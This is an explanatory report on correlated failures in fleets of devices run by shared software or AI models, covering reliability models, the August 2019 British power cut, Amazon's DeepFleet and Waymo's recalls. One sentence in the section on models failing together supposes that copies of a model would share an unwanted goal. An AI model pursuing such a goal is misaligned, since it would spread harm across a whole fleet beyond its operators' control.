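# Correlated failures when one AI model controls millions of physical devices

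## What is a correlated failure, and why does it matter?

Failures are correlated when many devices fail together more often than they would by chance. This has become a practical concern for cars, delivery robots, heat pumps, car chargers and solar inverters (which convert a panel's output into current the grid can use), because large numbers of them now depend on the same software. That software may be an AI model copied onto every device, a cloud service that every device consults, or a channel through which the manufacturer sends updates. A fleet is a set of devices that one organisation runs or updates, and its shared controller is the model, service or channel on which the whole fleet depends. Sharing a controller is cheap and often makes devices safer, since the manufacturer can correct a fault across the fleet at once, but the manufacturer can also introduce a fault in the same way.

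Most of the theory comes from nuclear engineering. A reactor has two or three pumps for one job so that it can lose a pump, and the precaution is worth little if a single cause disables all of them. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, start from probability. Two items are positively dependent when the failure of one makes the failure of the other more likely, so that

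Pr(both fail) > Pr(first fails) × Pr(second fails).

A common cause is one fault, input, command or outage that makes many devices fail, so their failures cluster. Engineers disagree about how to define this kind of failure. The nuclear industry's definition requires the failures to happen at the same time or close together. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 adds that they must bring down the system. Smith and Watson's 1980 definition excludes cascades, in which one failed item brings down the next. But real events tend to mix common causes with cascades, and cascades also produce clustered failures.

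Rausand and Lundteigen split a common cause into two parts. The root cause is the basic fault, and the coupling factor is the shared property that exposes several items to it. Their list of coupling factors includes the same design, hardware, software, maintenance staff, procedures, environment and location. The cars in a robotaxi fleet share nearly all of these except location. Physical separation only addresses location, so moving two cars to different cities doesn't protect them from a fault in the software they both run.

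### Four routes to a common cause

The cause of correlated failure most specific to AI is that copies of the same model receive the same kind of input. The copies have the same weights (the numbers set by training), so if one copy mishandles a situation, the others usually will too. Whether they fail at the same time depends on when each one encounters that situation. If an odd road sign stops one car today and another next week, the operator sees what look like two unrelated incidents. But a power cut that turns off every traffic signal in a city gives every car the same problem within minutes.

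A bad update or command, by contrast, breaks devices that were working. The fault may lie in a new model, ordinary code, a settings file or a mistaken instruction. The timing of the failures follows the timing of the release, so if every device takes the update in the same hour, they all break in that hour.

Devices with no internal fault can also fail when they lose a shared service, such as a cloud server, a mobile network or a login system. The severity depends on the fallback, which is what a device does when it cannot reach its normal controller. A heater that keeps to its last schedule is a nuisance at worst, but it is more serious when a car stops wherever it is, as has happened to robotaxi passengers in San Francisco and Wuhan.

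In the last and least intuitive route, devices react alike to one signal, each as its designers intended, and only the combined effect is harmful. This happened with British trains on 9 August 2019, when the grid frequency, the rate at which alternating current cycles, dipped from 50 hertz to 48.8. According to the Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020), 29 trains of two related classes shut down within 200 milliseconds of the frequency passing below 49 hertz. Siemens, the manufacturer, had programmed them to disconnect at that threshold. Most other trains on the network kept running normally.

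Siemens was partway through a software update across the fleet, and whether a driver could restart a train depended on its version. Drivers recovered seven trains on the older version, but 22 on the newer version went into a permanent lock-out that only a technician with a laptop could clear. Siemens had a sensible reason for the change, because drivers had been able to reset trains after faults that posed a real danger, such as fire. Requiring a technician is reasonable when the fault is inside one train, but a dip in grid frequency reaches every train at once. It seems nobody had considered how the rule would affect the whole fleet in that case. The regulator concluded that the collective shutdown was "in accordance with the software design, but was not an explicit intention".

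Devices can fail together even without a shared controller. On 22 July 2026, a fault on one 230-kilovolt line in the Dominion zone, which is centred on Virginia, led equipment drawing about 3,800 megawatts (MW) from the grid to switch to back-up power. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) described this as the largest such transfer that the regional grid operator, PJM, had experienced, and said the likely cause was how the equipment responds to brief voltage dips. PJM said the equipment belonged to data centres, and Emanuel Bernabeu, the chair of its operating committee, complained that they are too sensitive and "should not disconnect from the grid." Two similar events, in July 2024 and February 2025, had involved about 1,500 MW each. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, also traced a 1,500 MW drop in load exclusively to data centres.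 Each site was protecting its own computers, but the sites disconnected together because their protective settings were similar.

### A million devices, with and without a common cause

Suppose each device in a fleet of a million has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 100 devices fail daily, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 10. Most days have between 80 and 120 failures, and a day with 200 would be unlikely to occur even once in the age of the universe. The operator can therefore predict how many repair crews to hire.

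Now suppose a tenth of that probability comes from a cause that hits every device at once. Each device still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, with 9 in 100,000 from its own faults and 1 in 100,000 from the shared cause. The average is still about 100 failures a day, but the standard deviation rises to about 3,160 because all million devices fail together once in 100,000 days, or about 274 years. The chance that two particular devices fail on the same day is about a thousand times what it was.

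When devices fail independently, the standard deviation of the number of failures grows only with the square root of the fleet's size, so the fraction that fails varies less in a larger fleet. With a common cause, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the fleet's size, so adding devices doesn't make that fraction any steadier.

The figure of one event every 274 years is for a single fleet. With a hundred such fleets, independent of one another, a total failure would happen somewhere about every 2.7 years. The operator of any one fleet would have little warning. On an ordinary day about 90 of its devices fail, compared with 100 in a similar fleet whose devices fail independently, so it looks slightly more reliable. It also has a 96% chance of going ten years without a fleet-wide failure. A good record over a few years is therefore weak evidence about this kind of risk.

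Reliability engineers know this calculation as the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides a component's total failure probability, Q, into two parts,

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ,

where the first part is independent and the second takes out the whole group. Beta is the share of a component's failures that come from the common cause. The tenth in the example is an illustration, and the results move a good deal with it. In every row below the average is 100 failures a day.

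| Share of failures from the common cause (β) | Standard deviation of daily failures | One fleet fails entirely about once in | One of 100 fleets fails entirely about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | never, in practice | never, in practice |
| 0.5% | 707 | 5,480 years | 55 years |
| 10% | 3,160 | 274 years | 2.7 years |
| 30% | 5,480 | 91 years | 11 months |

The values of beta in the table have precedents in engineering checklists. Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist in IEC 61508, which has 37 questions on topics such as separation and training, yields between 0.5% and 5% for the computing part of a safety system and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for actuators such as valves. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, runs from 0.1% for the best design to 30% for the worst. Experts set the scores in both checklists by judgement, and critics of the IEC checklist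 find its scores arbitrary and unexplained. The figures also describe small groups of redundant parts in industrial plants, so there is little basis for applying them to a million cars. They may be too low for software, because every copy of a program contains the same bug, while wear in a pump's bearing affects only that pump.

The beta-factor model also errs in the other direction, because it allows only for single failures and total ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes in its risk handbook that nuclear operators have mostly replaced it with more detailed models. The NRC uses the alpha-factor model, which assigns separate probabilities to exactly one component having failed, exactly two, and so on up to the whole group, given that at least one has failed. For three pumps that means three probabilities, which engineers can estimate from records. A fleet of a million devices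 would need a million. Even for plant equipment, the NRC avoids defining large groups, partly because there is so little operating experience with them. It still sees a use for the beta-factor model where data are scarce or a simple approach is enough, and fleets of AI-controlled devices fit that description.

The standard deviation is smaller, but still large, when a shock disables only some of the devices. In the binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977, shocks occur at random and each component has a fixed probability of failing in each shock. If a shock disables a fifth of the devices instead of all of them, shocks must occur five times as often, about once in 55 years, to account for the same tenth of all failures. Each shock then disables some 200,000 devices. The standard deviation falls to about 1,410, still some 140 times the figure for independent failures.

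### Why harm can outrun the number of failures

Correlation matters because failed devices sometimes compete for something with a fixed capacity. If harm were proportional to the number of failures, the total over the centuries would be the same with or without the common cause, since the long-run average is 100 failures a day either way. This is roughly true for some devices. When a million smart speakers go silent for an afternoon, each owner is slightly annoyed, and it makes little difference that the failures coincide.

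Repair is the simplest of these. Suppose the operator of the million devices has enough crews to fix 120 a day, when about 100 usually fail each day. With independent failures, a broken device waits about a day. If all million break at once and each needs a visit, the last one waits some 8,300 days, or 23 years, and the average wait is half that. The total is about four billion device-days of lost service, compared with about a million if the same failures were spread over 27 years. Doubling the number of simultaneous failures doubles both the number of devices waiting and the average wait, so the total delay quadruples. A real operator would hire more people, or reset the devices remotely if it could, but the rule still holds for the hours or days before extra help arrives, and that may be when delays matter most.

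The stranded trains are a small example of this limit. The Office of Rail and Road found that there were too few technicians for the number of stopped trains. Eighteen set out at once to deal with 22 lock-outs, some of them in places that were hard to reach. The stopped trains also blocked the track, trapping two working trains of another class behind them. In all, 29 trains stopped, and the disruption led operators to cancel 371 services outright and 220 in part across the network that day. Full service returned within 24 hours, and the regulator judged the disruption modest for an event that covered so much of the country.

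Something similar happens on roads. Traffic can steer around one stopped car on a two-lane street. If a second car stops beside it, the two block the street, and a tow truck cannot get through either.

A third fixed resource is a power grid's spare capacity, and here the change is abrupt. Customers don't notice a sudden loss below a certain size, but the operator has to cut people off if the loss is any larger.

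### How a power grid absorbs a shock

A grid stores very little electricity, so generation has to match demand from second to second. The grid's frequency shows how closely they match. It is normally about 50 hertz in Britain and 60 in most of the Americas, and it falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. If it moves too far from its normal level, generators disconnect to prevent damage, which removes more supply and makes a shortage worse.

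Three things can keep a sudden loss from starting that spiral. Inertia acts first. The heavy spinning machines in conventional power stations are locked to the grid's frequency, and as they slow down, their stored energy flows into the network. This cannot make up for the loss, but it slows the fall in frequency and gives reserves a few seconds to respond. Wind and solar farms provide little inertia by default, so a grid that relies on them has less time. Reserves are generation, storage or flexible demand that the operator keeps ready, some of it responding automatically within seconds and some on instruction. The last resort is load shedding, in which relays disconnect blocks of customers when frequency falls to a set level, so that the rest of the grid keeps running.

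*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019), a study of whether hijacked appliances could black out a grid, describes the usual rule for how much reserve a grid needs, the N-1 criterion. A grid with N components must be able to lose any one of them, such as a generator or a transmission line, and still supply its customers. The rule is mandatory for the high-voltage network, where a collapse can take days to repair, but does not apply to the local wires that feed a neighbourhood. Britain's standard similarly requires the operator to cover the largest loss of supply that a credible fault could cause. In August 2019 that meant 1,000 MW of automatic back-up, enough to replace the biggest generator, according to National Grid ESO (2020), the operator at the time.

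The loss that stopped the trains was about twice that size. According to Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), the energy regulator's investigation, it began at 16:52 with a lightning strike on a transmission line, a routine fault that protective equipment cleared within 80 milliseconds. The disturbance tripped about 150 MW of small local generators. The Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm lost 737 MW when its voltage controls became unstable, and a steam turbine at Little Barford power station shut down at almost the same moment, removing another 244 MW. Frequency then fell fast enough to trigger a safety setting shared by many older small generators, which disconnected an estimated 350 to 430 MW more and brought the total loss to around 1,500 MW.

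The reserves halted the fall at 49.1 hertz after 25 seconds, and frequency had begun to recover when a gas turbine at Little Barford shut down. As frequency reached 49 hertz, another 200 MW of generation was lost, possibly because more small generators were set to disconnect at that level. This brought the total loss to at least 1,990 MW. At 48.8 hertz load shedding began, and local networks cut off 892 MW of demand, about 4% of the national total, leaving 1.15 million customers without power. Frequency was back to normal within five minutes of the lightning strike, and everyone had electricity again within 45 minutes.

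On the whole the safeguards worked, and a loss twice the size planned for caused only a short, partial outage. Huang and colleagues describe load shedding as a procedure that spares hospitals, but here two hospitals and Newcastle airport lost their supply and fell back on their own backup generators. The failure of small generators on the local networks is the part most relevant to fleets. None of them could have disrupted the grid alone, and the networks did not monitor their output in real time. But they shared a few settings, so the falling frequency disconnected them in blocks of hundreds of megawatts when the grid was already short of power. An N-1 calculation that goes down the list of components will find the biggest power station but miss a million chargers on one update channel, because each charger is listed, if at all, as something very small.

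The same reasoning applies in reverse when demand suddenly disappears. After the data centres dropped off the grid in July 2026, there was too much power, and PJM had to lower the voltage as well as restore the balance between supply and demand. It restored the balance within nine minutes, against a limit of 30.

A grid can also fail because of voltage problems alone, which power reserves do not fix. On 28 April 2025, all of continental Spain and Portugal lost electricity. The expert panel report *28 April 2025 Blackout*, published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to a combination of causes, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control, which led to fast-rising voltage and a cascade of generators disconnecting. It was the first blackout of its kind in Europe. Solar inverters and large loads affect voltage as well as frequency, so a fleet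 whose total power is within the reserve could still cause trouble if all of it switched at once in the wrong part of the network.

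## How many physical devices does one AI model control today?

Amazon comes closest to having one AI model control millions of devices. It has deployed a million warehouse robots and built a family of AI models, called DeepFleet, to coordinate them. But its published results only cover predicting where the robots will go, and other software was still planning their movements when those results were published. Robotaxi companies let AI make more of the decisions, but their fleets are far smaller. Waymo, the leading operator in the United States, has about 4,000 cars.

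### Three ways to share a controller

The simplest arrangement is to put a copy of one model on every device. Robotaxis work this way, with onboard software that interprets sensor readings and controls steering and braking. Devices running copies of one model fail together only when many of them encounter the same problem at once.

A warehouse can instead have one central model direct every robot on the floor. The robots can then fail together without encountering anything in common. If the model misjudges a queue at one workstation, it may send bad orders to hundreds of robots, including some nowhere near the queue. If the model goes offline, all the robots stop receiving orders. But a central model can plan for the combined effect of its orders, for example by not sending every robot down the same aisle. Devices that decide separately, as the British trains did, can't easily do this.

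Devices can also run different software and share only a vendor's cloud service or update channel. A company's heaters, cameras and door locks may have no model in common, but a failed login server can affect all of them. Some solar inverter makers can reach gigawatts of capacity through such channels. This arrangement doesn't require AI, and it probably covers more devices than the other two.

Each arrangement opens a different mix of the four routes to correlated failure.

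| Arrangement | Same model meets the same kind of input | Bad update or command | Loss of a shared service | Same reaction to one signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of one model on each device | Yes | Yes, if one channel updates them all | Only if the devices also need remote help or data | Yes |
| One central model directs many devices | One misjudged input can be enough | Yes | Yes | Less likely, if the model plans for the whole fleet |
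| Different software, one vendor's cloud or update channel | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the programs share a rule or setting |

Real fleets mix these arrangements, and Amazon's is a good example.

### Amazon's million robots

In mid-2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, at a warehouse in Japan, and that its network spanned more than 300 sites. *Amazon ma już milion robotów* (Łysoń, 2026) still put the fleet at a million in October 2026. Fewer robots may be at work now, since a count of robots deployed since 2012 could include some that Amazon has retired. Amazon's researchers wrote of "hundreds of thousands" in August 2025.

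There are also several kinds of robot. Hercules robots lift and carry shelves of stock, Pegasus robots carry single packages on a small conveyor belt, and Proteus robots move heavy carts through areas where people are walking. A fault in the software for one kind might leave the others working, but the package carriers would be of little use if the warehouse could not move its shelves.

A million robots across 300 sites is about 3,300 per site. Robots in different buildings never get in each other's way, so there is little reason to plan their movements together, and *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) treats each warehouse floor as a separate problem. A central coordinator gives each robot on the floor its tasks, such as fetching a shelf and taking it to a workstation. If a DeepFleet model took over that job, each copy would direct a few thousand robots, and controlling all million would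 require copies in hundreds of buildings. An error in how one copy handled a queue would stay inside one building, but a flaw in the model would be present in all of them.

### How DeepFleet works

DeepFleet is a set of four neural networks that Amazon trained on records of robot movements to predict what each robot will do next, much as a language model is trained to predict the next word. Their design is based on that of language models, but the headline over an article by Joey Durham, a senior manager at Amazon Robotics, is misleading because it calls them large language models.

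The researchers represent a floor as a grid of locations joined by permitted moves. Each robot has a position, a heading and a goal, and is either carrying something or not. At each step it can move forward, turn, load or unload, or wait. The model predicts the next step from the recent history of the floor. The researchers feed each prediction back in to get the following one, until they have a forecast of the next minute.

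The four models differ mainly in how much of the floor they use as input. The most successful, the robot-centric model, processes one robot at a time, using data on that robot, the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest floor locations and the 100 nearest objects, such as shelves. Training adjusts its weights to make the robot's actual next action as probable as possible. In a forecast, the same weights produce a prediction for every robot on the floor. An ordinary program then applies the predicted moves one robot at a time. At least in simulation, this program enforces the rule against collisions by making a robot wait if another has already reserved the space ahead.

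To test the models, the researchers used seven days of data from seven floors that they had kept out of training. They measured how far the predicted paths strayed from the real ones, after lining the two up in time as well as possible. They also measured congestion, as the share of travel time that robots lose to each other:

congestion = (actual travel time − travel time with no other robots in the way) ÷ actual travel time.

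If trips take 100 seconds and would take 80 on a clear floor, congestion is 20%. The robot-centric model's 3.4% error is relative to the true figure, so here it would predict a value within about 0.7 percentage points of 20%.

| Model | How it represents the floor | Parameters | Training data, robot-hours | Path error, metres | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | Each robot and its nearest surroundings | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 | 3.4% |
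| Graph-floor | A network of linked locations | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 | 14.2% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot, plus the whole floor | 840 million | 700,000 | 16.1 | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | A picture with one pixel per location | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 | 187% |

The robot-floor model best predicted when robots would load and unload. The image-floor model did badly, and its predicted robots sometimes jumped across the floor from one second to the next. The researchers caution that the models differ too much in size for a direct comparison, and they were also trained on different amounts of data. But the two smallest models had the lowest path errors, so the researchers concluded that giving every robot a view of the whole floor wastes parameters.

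These scores measure how well DeepFleet imitates the existing system, not how well it would run a floor. A model that found better routes than the current software would score worse on path error. The test also provides little evidence about correlated failure, because seven days of data are unlikely to contain many of the rare events, such as a sudden loss of power or a blocked main aisle, in which a model might fail on every floor.

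### Is DeepFleet in charge of the robots?

Amazon's statements about whether DeepFleet already directs robots are not fully consistent. In its announcement, Amazon said that DeepFleet "will coordinate" robots across the network and cut their travel time by 10%. Durham (2025) writes in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets* that it can already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, and that this makes the deployment of robots 10% more efficient. But he ends the article by saying that Amazon is first using the models to predict congestion, and that having them assign tasks is a longer-term goal. The *DeepFleet* paper reports no trial in which a model directed real robots, and describes uses in warehouses as still under development. Neither the announcement nor the article explains how Amazon measured the 10%.

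In 2025, DeepFleet most likely only forecast where traffic would build up, and conventional planning software used the forecast when choosing tasks and routes. Durham mentions that this software already used all the computing time available to it, which is one reason to want a fast learned forecast. If DeepFleet fails, the planning software can in principle ignore its forecasts and choose somewhat worse routes. The paper doesn't discuss how staff or local controls would override the model, but a model that only makes forecasts hardly needs an override.

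Turning these models from advisers into controllers may take little technical work. The graph-floor model already produces an action for every robot in one pass, and the researchers judged the image-floor model, despite its poor accuracy, fast enough for a controller that updates one to five times a second. They also found that larger models trained on more data predict better. From this trend, they estimated that a graph-floor model with about a billion parameters, some 80 times the size of the one they tested, would need only a few weeks of training on a small cluster of chips. This gives Amazon a reason to pool data from all its warehouses into one large model. Separate models for different sites would limit the spread of a flaw, but each would have less data to train on.

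Amazon doesn't rely only on learned models, though. *Lazy gas, hot gas, and a thousand robots* (Khan, 2026) describes a way to route robots using optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move things from one arrangement to another. The method finds near-optimal routes for a whole warehouse. People still make other decisions. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes Project Eluna, an AI agent that helps warehouse operators make decisions. The same announcement introduced Blue Jay, a system of coordinated robot arms that was out of use four months later, so a launch is weak evidence that a system is running at scale.

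More of the AI may also move onto the robots. In June 2026 Amazon unveiled a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). If thousands of these robots ran the same language model, they could all misunderstand the same instruction, and a better central planner wouldn't prevent that.

### Robotaxis

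A robotaxi has no human driver, so its onboard software makes moment-to-moment decisions without a person ready to correct them. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the driving comes from learned models and how much from ordinary code. The distinction matters little when a shared release has a fault, because every car that installs the release gets both. A recall of Waymo's software can cover thousands of cars.

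*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, says the company reportedly wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Stumpf also says the expansion will require more teleoperators, who help cars remotely. Their help depends on a working network and enough staff for all the cars that need help at once.

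The number of cars in one city matters more for traffic than the national total. Waymo does not publish city figures, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, out of 13 metropolitan areas. A power cut in San Francisco could therefore affect about a third of the fleet, and a bad update could affect all of it. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. At that rate, stopping every Waymo car in California for an hour would disrupt about 2,000 rides on average, and more at busy times.

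Baidu, the Chinese technology company, runs a similar service called Apollo Go. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) summarises the company's results for the third quarter of 2026. According to those results, the service had reached 30 cities by October, including places where it is only testing, such as London. The results don't include a total fleet size. The cars drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the quarter, or 370,000 a day. If each car covers between 200 and 400 kilometres a day, which is a guess, that would take roughly 900 to 1,800 cars.

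### Devices with an owner at hand

Private cars and household devices are much more numerous, but AI usually has less control over them. A driver-assistance model may steer and brake, but the driver can take over. This safeguard works best when a fault is obvious and develops slowly, and less well when thousands of inattentive drivers must react within a second.

In homes, central control often means deciding when devices run. An aggregator, a company that controls many small energy devices as one resource, may use a learned model to forecast demand and then tell car chargers or heat pumps when to run. The charger's own electronics limit the current, a thermostat keeps the room within a set range, and the owner can usually cancel the schedule. These local controls protect the house but do little for the grid, because a charger can stay within its own limits while starting at the same moment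 as a hundred thousand others.

A voice assistant interprets a request and sends a command to a lamp or heater, whose own controls carry it out. Large totals for "connected" devices are easy to misread. A speaker company may be able to reach millions of appliances through its cloud, but the assistant normally acts on one household's appliances when somebody there asks. An outage could disable voice control in all the connected homes at once, but wall switches would keep working.

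### How much of this is still a projection?

Amazon's software already moves about a million robots, but control of them all by a single AI model was still a projection when Amazon last described DeepFleet's role in detail. AI does control robotaxis, but they number only in the thousands. Even if Waymo reached 20,000 cars on schedule and then quintupled its fleet every 14 months, a pace that would be very hard to sustain, it would not have a million until late 2030.

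A fault in an update channel or a cloud service can reach a large fleet whether or not the devices run AI. At Amazon, the risk depends largely on how the company releases new versions of DeepFleet. Amazon's announcement and the *DeepFleet* paper leave open whether every building runs the same version, and whether the older planning software could take over from a faulty one. If DeepFleet came to direct the robots and all 300 sites switched to a new version on the same night, one flaw could reach the whole fleet, even though each copy of the model would direct only a few thousand robots.

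## Do AI models fail on the same inputs?

Copies of one model generally fail on the same inputs because they have the same weights. Cars on the road never receive exactly the same sensor data, since one may be further from the traffic cones and another may have the sun behind it, so the copies share a tendency to mishandle a certain kind of situation. They would share an unwanted goal in the same way. In Waymo's recalls, though, only a handful of cars have failed at once. The overlap between models from different makers is harder to judge, but there are good reasons to expect some.

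### One flaw in 3,871 cars

Waymo decided on a recall in June 2026 and reported both how many cars had the flaw and when it showed. US manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The word "recall" is a little misleading here, since Waymo owns its robotaxis and can usually correct them with a software update.

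According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the recall covered 3,871 Waymo cars, all those able to drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect. The cars could enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed, either because the software failed to recognise the zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard.

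The filing lists 13 entries and mentions "other events" without counting them. Thirteen cars would be about one in 300 of those with the flaw, and the entries happened in two metropolitan areas over five weeks, so the fleet as a whole kept running. One entry happened in Phoenix on 11 April and five more there on 19 April, when cars drove past signs closing the ramps. Seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Twelve of the 13 fell on two days, which independent failures would hardly ever produce. Most likely, several cars met the same road works, or very similar ones, within hours of each other.

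A flaw in every car thus produced small local bursts of failures. The size of a burst depends on how many cars pass the trigger before somebody notices, and on what fraction of them fail. The filing doesn't give that fraction. Other Waymo cars may have handled the same closures correctly, and without a count of them it is impossible to tell whether the software failed nearly every time or one time in fifty.

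### Waymo's other recalls

Waymo filed at least five other recalls in 2025 and 2026. The number of cars in each mostly reflects the size of the fleet at the time, rather than how many cars malfunctioned.

| Filed | Cars | What the cars did | Reported events | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Several collisions, no injuries | New software, on every car by 26 December 2024 |
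| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped for a school bus, then set off too early | 12 citations, no collisions | New software, 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water on faster roads but did not stop | One | Limits on where and when cars drive, imposed the same day |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | At least 13 | New software, 16 to 29 June, plus better information on closures and more remote help |
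| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 11, no collisions or injuries | No freeway driving until a software fix is ready |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for an officer's hand signals | One collision | New software, complete by 6 November |

Some triggers are more likely than others to affect many cars at once. A chain across a driveway stays in place, and cars reach it one at a time. Waymo finished that repair more than four months before it reported the recall (NHTSA, 2025), and the collisions injured nobody (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*). School buses are spread around a city but run at the same hours. Flood water could be much worse, because one storm can flood roads across a whole city within an hour.

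The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted the whole fleet that day, using weather controls and map changes, and decided on a recall four days later. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. This quick response is the strongest argument for a shared controller, because one car's mistake led to a precaution in every car within hours, which no company could achieve with several thousand human drivers.

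Engineers can also impose this kind of restriction before they understand the fault, but the whole fleet loses service at once. In November 2026, Waymo took every car off the freeways because of the closed-lane fault, which had occurred 11 times.

### A weakness that came from two reasonable features

The school-bus recall is the best documented of the six, and it shows how a fleet can acquire a shared weakness that nobody intended. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses, and that feature had caused no trouble of this kind before. Then a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting behind a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car set off again while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

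Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known event came on 22 September. During October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and the last car received it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first event, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Twelve citations over roughly the same period were enough to establish a pattern, but they were few for a fleet of 3,067 cars, and a test of the August release on a few cars for a few days could easily have missed the pattern.

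Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. This comparison is only partly fair. Human drivers share bad habits too, but those in one city don't all pick up a new one within the same two weeks, as cars running the same software can.

### When the fix doesn't hold

Two of the six problems came back. NHTSA has opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether Waymo's school-bus fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it knows of happened after Waymo said every car had the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and that schools in Atlanta recorded six more. NHTSA has not yet established whether the later incidents have the same cause as the earlier ones.

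The construction zones are a clearer case, at least in outward behaviour. After its cars entered construction zones in Phoenix in April, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. Cars entered construction zones in the Bay Area in May. By 29 June, every driverless car had software meant to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them. Citing the recall documents, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, and that three cars drove into coned-off lanes three days later.

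These failures also came close together. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. If that date and the one in the recall documents are both right, two groups of three cars failed within a week. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the state's complaint of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones."

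A fix can reach every car and still not work, probably because engineers correct the examples they have, and a learned weakness usually covers more than those examples. A road closure can consist of a sign on a ramp, a line of cones, a parked truck with an arrow board, or a police car driving slowly across the lanes. Software that now handles the first two may still misread the others, and every car would then have the same remaining weakness.

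These failures have caused little harm. The only collisions in the six recalls were with barriers, except for one at an intersection. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car there had followed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer. Rivers notes that Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A fleet can be much safer than people on average even if every car is prone to the same mistake, so an average crash rate gives very little information about whether the cars share a weakness.

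### Models from different makers

Suppose a city's robotaxis came from two companies. Would a closure that fooled one company's cars fool the other's?

Waymo's flood and closed-lane recalls cover both the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system, so the newer generation shared the older one's weaknesses. This is weak evidence that different models fail on the same inputs, because Waymo presumably reuses data, tests and code between generations, and the systems of two rival companies would have less in common.

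Different AI models could still have a good deal in common, most obviously their training data. Makers of language models all draw heavily on the public web, so a popular misconception, or a gap in what people write about, can end up in many models. Most large models also use variants of one architecture, the transformer, and models with similar designs and training may find similar shortcuts. The most direct source of similarity is a common base model. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many developers adapt one that somebody else has released. Two products with different names may then contain mostly the same learned material, and a buyer who chose both for variety would get less of it than expected.

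These arguments are based on how developers build models. To measure the actual overlap, researchers have to compare the models' mistakes. The overall rate of agreement is a poor measure, because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right. Suppose two models each answer 80% of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 40 questions, and if they also picked randomly among the three wrong options, they would give the same wrong answer on about 13. If either count were much higher, that would be a sign of correlated errors.

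Models failing together more often than the simple calculation predicts would not prove a common cause, because some questions are hard for everyone. Choosing the same wrong answer is stronger evidence, but one wrong option may be far more tempting than the others, and occasionally the models are right and the answer key is wrong. For somebody who depends on both models, the overlap matters more than the explanation, since two cars that misread a flooded road both end up in the water even if the cause was only that the road was hard to read.

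### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations rely on one algorithm, or on algorithms with shared parts. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole crop in a field planted with a single variety. Farmers plant a single variety anyway because it gives the best yield, and companies have much the same reason to converge on one model.

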